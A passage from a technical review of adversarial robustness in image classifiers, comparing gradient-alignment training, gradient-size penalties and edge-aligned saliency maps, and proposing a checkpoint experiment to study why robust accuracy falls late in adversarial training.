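| Aligned, one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned, class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned, nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

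Larger values of λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images, alignment with the diffusion model gave 65.96% robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 46.33% for the better of two adversarially trained networks.

These results show that training for gradient direction can produce robustness without adversarial examples, but they don't show that readability is the reason, because the simplest targets also make the function smooth. If r_c is a fixed image representing class c, the target r_c − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r_c‖². A network that matched these targets exactly could score each class by how close the image is to r_c. The difference between any two such scores is linear in the pixels, so it has no curvature. These targets produced most of the ℓ2 robustness, even though one arbitrary picture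 per class is a poor description of what people look for in an image.

Ganz and colleagues also added their term to adversarial training. With ℓ2 training of a ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73%. With TRADES and a Wide ResNet-34-10, it rose from 43.54% to 45.78% under ℓ∞. They did not compare best and last checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the term reduces the fall in robust accuracy. Without the term, their TRADES network's robust accuracy was about nine points below that of the best checkpoint in Wang and colleagues' TRADES run and about two points below that of the last checkpoint, so it may already have overfitted. If so, the 2.24-point gain could come from a smaller fall, a higher peak or both.

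### Penalising the size of the gradient on clean images

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* takes the opposite approach and penalises only the gradient's size. Its networks also train on clean images, with the loss

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁

where σ = 0.225 corrects for the scaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Up to a constant factor, the second term is the slope penalty that adversarial training applies implicitly.

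On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, a Swin-B transformer trained this way reached 51.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training with three PGD steps reached 56.12% but took about 1.6 times as long per batch. Clean accuracy was similar, at 77.78% and 77.20%. At a budget of 1/255, the difference in robust accuracy was only 0.42 points.

Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse on large datasets, and the paper attributes this largely to the activation function. It compares three activation functions in a ResNet-50, again using AutoAttack on ImageNet.

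| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 30.58% | 33.40% |

The slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly from one linear piece to the next and is hard to reduce through training. This may help explain why a gradient penalty reduced the fall in robust accuracy by only about a quarter in Li and Spratling's CIFAR-10 experiments, which used a network that normally has ReLU units. The penalty might work better with a smooth activation function.

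The paper shows that the penalised transformer avoided catastrophic overfitting over 100 epochs, whereas one-step training collapsed. It does not test whether penalising gradients prevents robust overfitting, and its training recipe included strong augmentation and weight averaging, which together can be enough to prevent it.

Gradients measured only on clean images can also be misleading. On clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained transformers had the same average gradient length, 0.31, and almost the same curvature relative to that length. But along the path of an attack, both slope and curvature rose faster in the penalised transformer, which was less robust.

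### Do gradients that follow edges make a network robust?

The same paper also correlates the saliency map with how strongly brightness changes at each pixel, which is high along edges. For an ordinary Swin-B the correlation was −0.45, so its gradients tended to be larger in flat regions. It was +0.56 for both the penalised network and the adversarially trained one.

The researchers then trained a Swin-B on clean images, using a cosine loss to align its class-score gradients with the edges. Robust accuracy reached 35.02%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. As in the experiments by Ganz and colleagues, the loss does not depend on the gradient's length, but the length may still have shrunk during training. The paper does not report gradient length for this network.

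A network can have a readable saliency map and still have little robustness. In one variant, the researchers aligned a ResNet-50's saliency map with the edges instead of aligning its signed gradient. A saliency map contains only absolute values, so the network could match the edges while its gradient switched sign rapidly from pixel to pixel. The cosine similarity reached 0.96, but robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 2.80%. Aligning the signed gradients gave a lower similarity, 0.74, but raised robust accuracy to 25.46%.

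Among robust networks, edge alignment is also a poor indicator of the degree of robustness. The edge-trained Swin-B had the highest correlation, +0.61, even though it was much less robust than the other two. A loss of five or eight points of robust accuracy could therefore leave this correlation unchanged.

### Why size and direction need separate measurements

A function's gradients can keep their meaning as it becomes steeper, and they can be meaningless even when it is nearly flat. As in the earlier example, all data lie on the horizontal axis and the class depends on the sign of x₁. The table gives four linear scores and the Euclidean distance from the data point (1, 0) to each score's decision boundary.

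| Score | Length of gradient | Share of squared length pointing off the data | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂ | 3.2 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 30x₁ + 10x₂ | 31.6 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 3x₁ + 9x₂ | 9.5 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 0.3x₁ + 0.9x₂ | 0.95 | 90% | 0.32 |

The steepest function is one of the two most robust, and the flattest is one of the two least robust. For a linear classifier, only the gradient's direction affects robustness, because multiplying the score by a constant does not move the decision boundary. In a deep network, the gradient's size matters relative to how far the correct class's score is above the others.

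The average size of the loss gradient can also change because more attacks succeed. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average ℓ1 norm was 10.96 for images that resisted a ten-step attack and 75.90 for images that did not. If another eight percent of all images stopped resisting the attack, and each group's average stayed the same, the overall average would rise by about 14%. A rise in average gradient size as robust accuracy falls may therefore reflect only the larger share of successful attacks.

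Class-score gradients have a different weakness. Adding the same function of the image to every class score can change all of their gradients without changing any probability, loss or decision. A saliency map of one score could therefore become noisier with no effect on robustness. The gradient of the difference between two scores would stay the same.

### What the explanations predict

The main explanations for the fall in robust accuracy imply different changes in the input gradient, described below. Only Wang and colleagues have tested their prediction.

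| Explanation | Size of the gradient | Direction of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The network memorises hard images | Loss gradient shrinks on training images and grows on misclassified test images, mostly through confidence | Gets worse mainly on test images that resemble memorised ones |
| The network stops using shared features | No clear prediction | Highlights fewer parts of the object, but stays on the object |
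| The network associates non-robust features with the wrong class | No clear prediction | Attacks on test images add fewer features of the class they produce |
| Curvature rises | Grows more on test images than on training images | Changes faster within the budget, but may stay readable at the image itself |
| The training attack becomes too weak | Grows on training and test images, even relative to the lead of the correct class | Becomes more like an ordinary network's on both |

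Sharpness in the weights is missing from the table because it makes no direct prediction about input gradients.

### An experiment across checkpoints

The measurements would need only existing methods and checkpoints from suitable runs. The weights released by Rice and colleagues might be enough for a first look, but a proper test needs frequent checkpoints and repeated runs.

1. Train several PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the usual 200-epoch schedule, from different random starts. Save a checkpoint every few epochs from epoch 90.
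2. Train comparison networks in which robust accuracy does not fall. One set could use generated images, and another could leave out small-loss images, which prevented the fall in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.
3. For the same training and test images at every checkpoint, compute the gradient of the difference between the correct class's score and each wrong class's score, both at the image and at random points within the budget.
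4. Measure size relative to the lead of the correct class, and measure direction separately.
5. Check whether any change in direction starts before or after robust test accuracy peaks.

For step 4, a suitable measure of size is

r(x) = min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓ(z_y − z_j)‖₁

If the scores were linear, r(x) would be the largest per-pixel change that a correctly classified image could undergo without being misclassified. Doubling all the scores leaves r(x) the same, so confidence alone cannot change it.

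Several published measures could track the gradient's direction. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) uses the alignment between the saliency map and the image. Srinivas and colleagues' comparison with a diffusion model is more demanding, but it should keep the gradient's signs. The Gini index that Bhusal and colleagues used would measure sparsity. DiffROAR, the retraining test by Shah and colleagues, could compare faithfulness at the best and last checkpoints, though it requires training two new networks for every share of pixels tested.

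Repeated runs matter because changing only the random seed can clearly change a network's saliency maps, as *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) found. A change between checkpoints therefore means little unless it is larger than the change over the same epochs in the comparison networks.

Averages over the whole test set could hide the effect. In the run by Wei and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points, or 530 of 10,000 test images. If an alignment score fell by 0.2 on those images and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by only about 0.01. Grouping images by what happened to them at the last checkpoint would repeat the selection problem of the heat maps. Grouping them by r(x) at the best checkpoint would be better, with that checkpoint chosen using other images.

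If alignment drops on test images but not on training images, memorisation is a more likely cause than a weak attack. If alignment at the images stays the same but the gradient changes faster around them, rising curvature is more likely. If the gradients become sparser but remain on the object, that would support the explanation that the network has lost shared features. If the gradients don't change direction, that would mean a network can lose robustness on new images while its gradients stay as readable as before.

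These measurements would not show whether a change in the gradients causes the fall. To test this, one could train a network with the alignment term by Ganz and colleagues added from epoch 100 onwards, and a second network with the same term but targets taken from other images. Both terms make the training images harder to fit, so their weights should be chosen to give the two networks the same robust training accuracy. If only the correct targets reduced the fall, the direction of the gradient would matter in its own right. If both reduced it equally, the benefit would more likely come from fitting the training images less closely.
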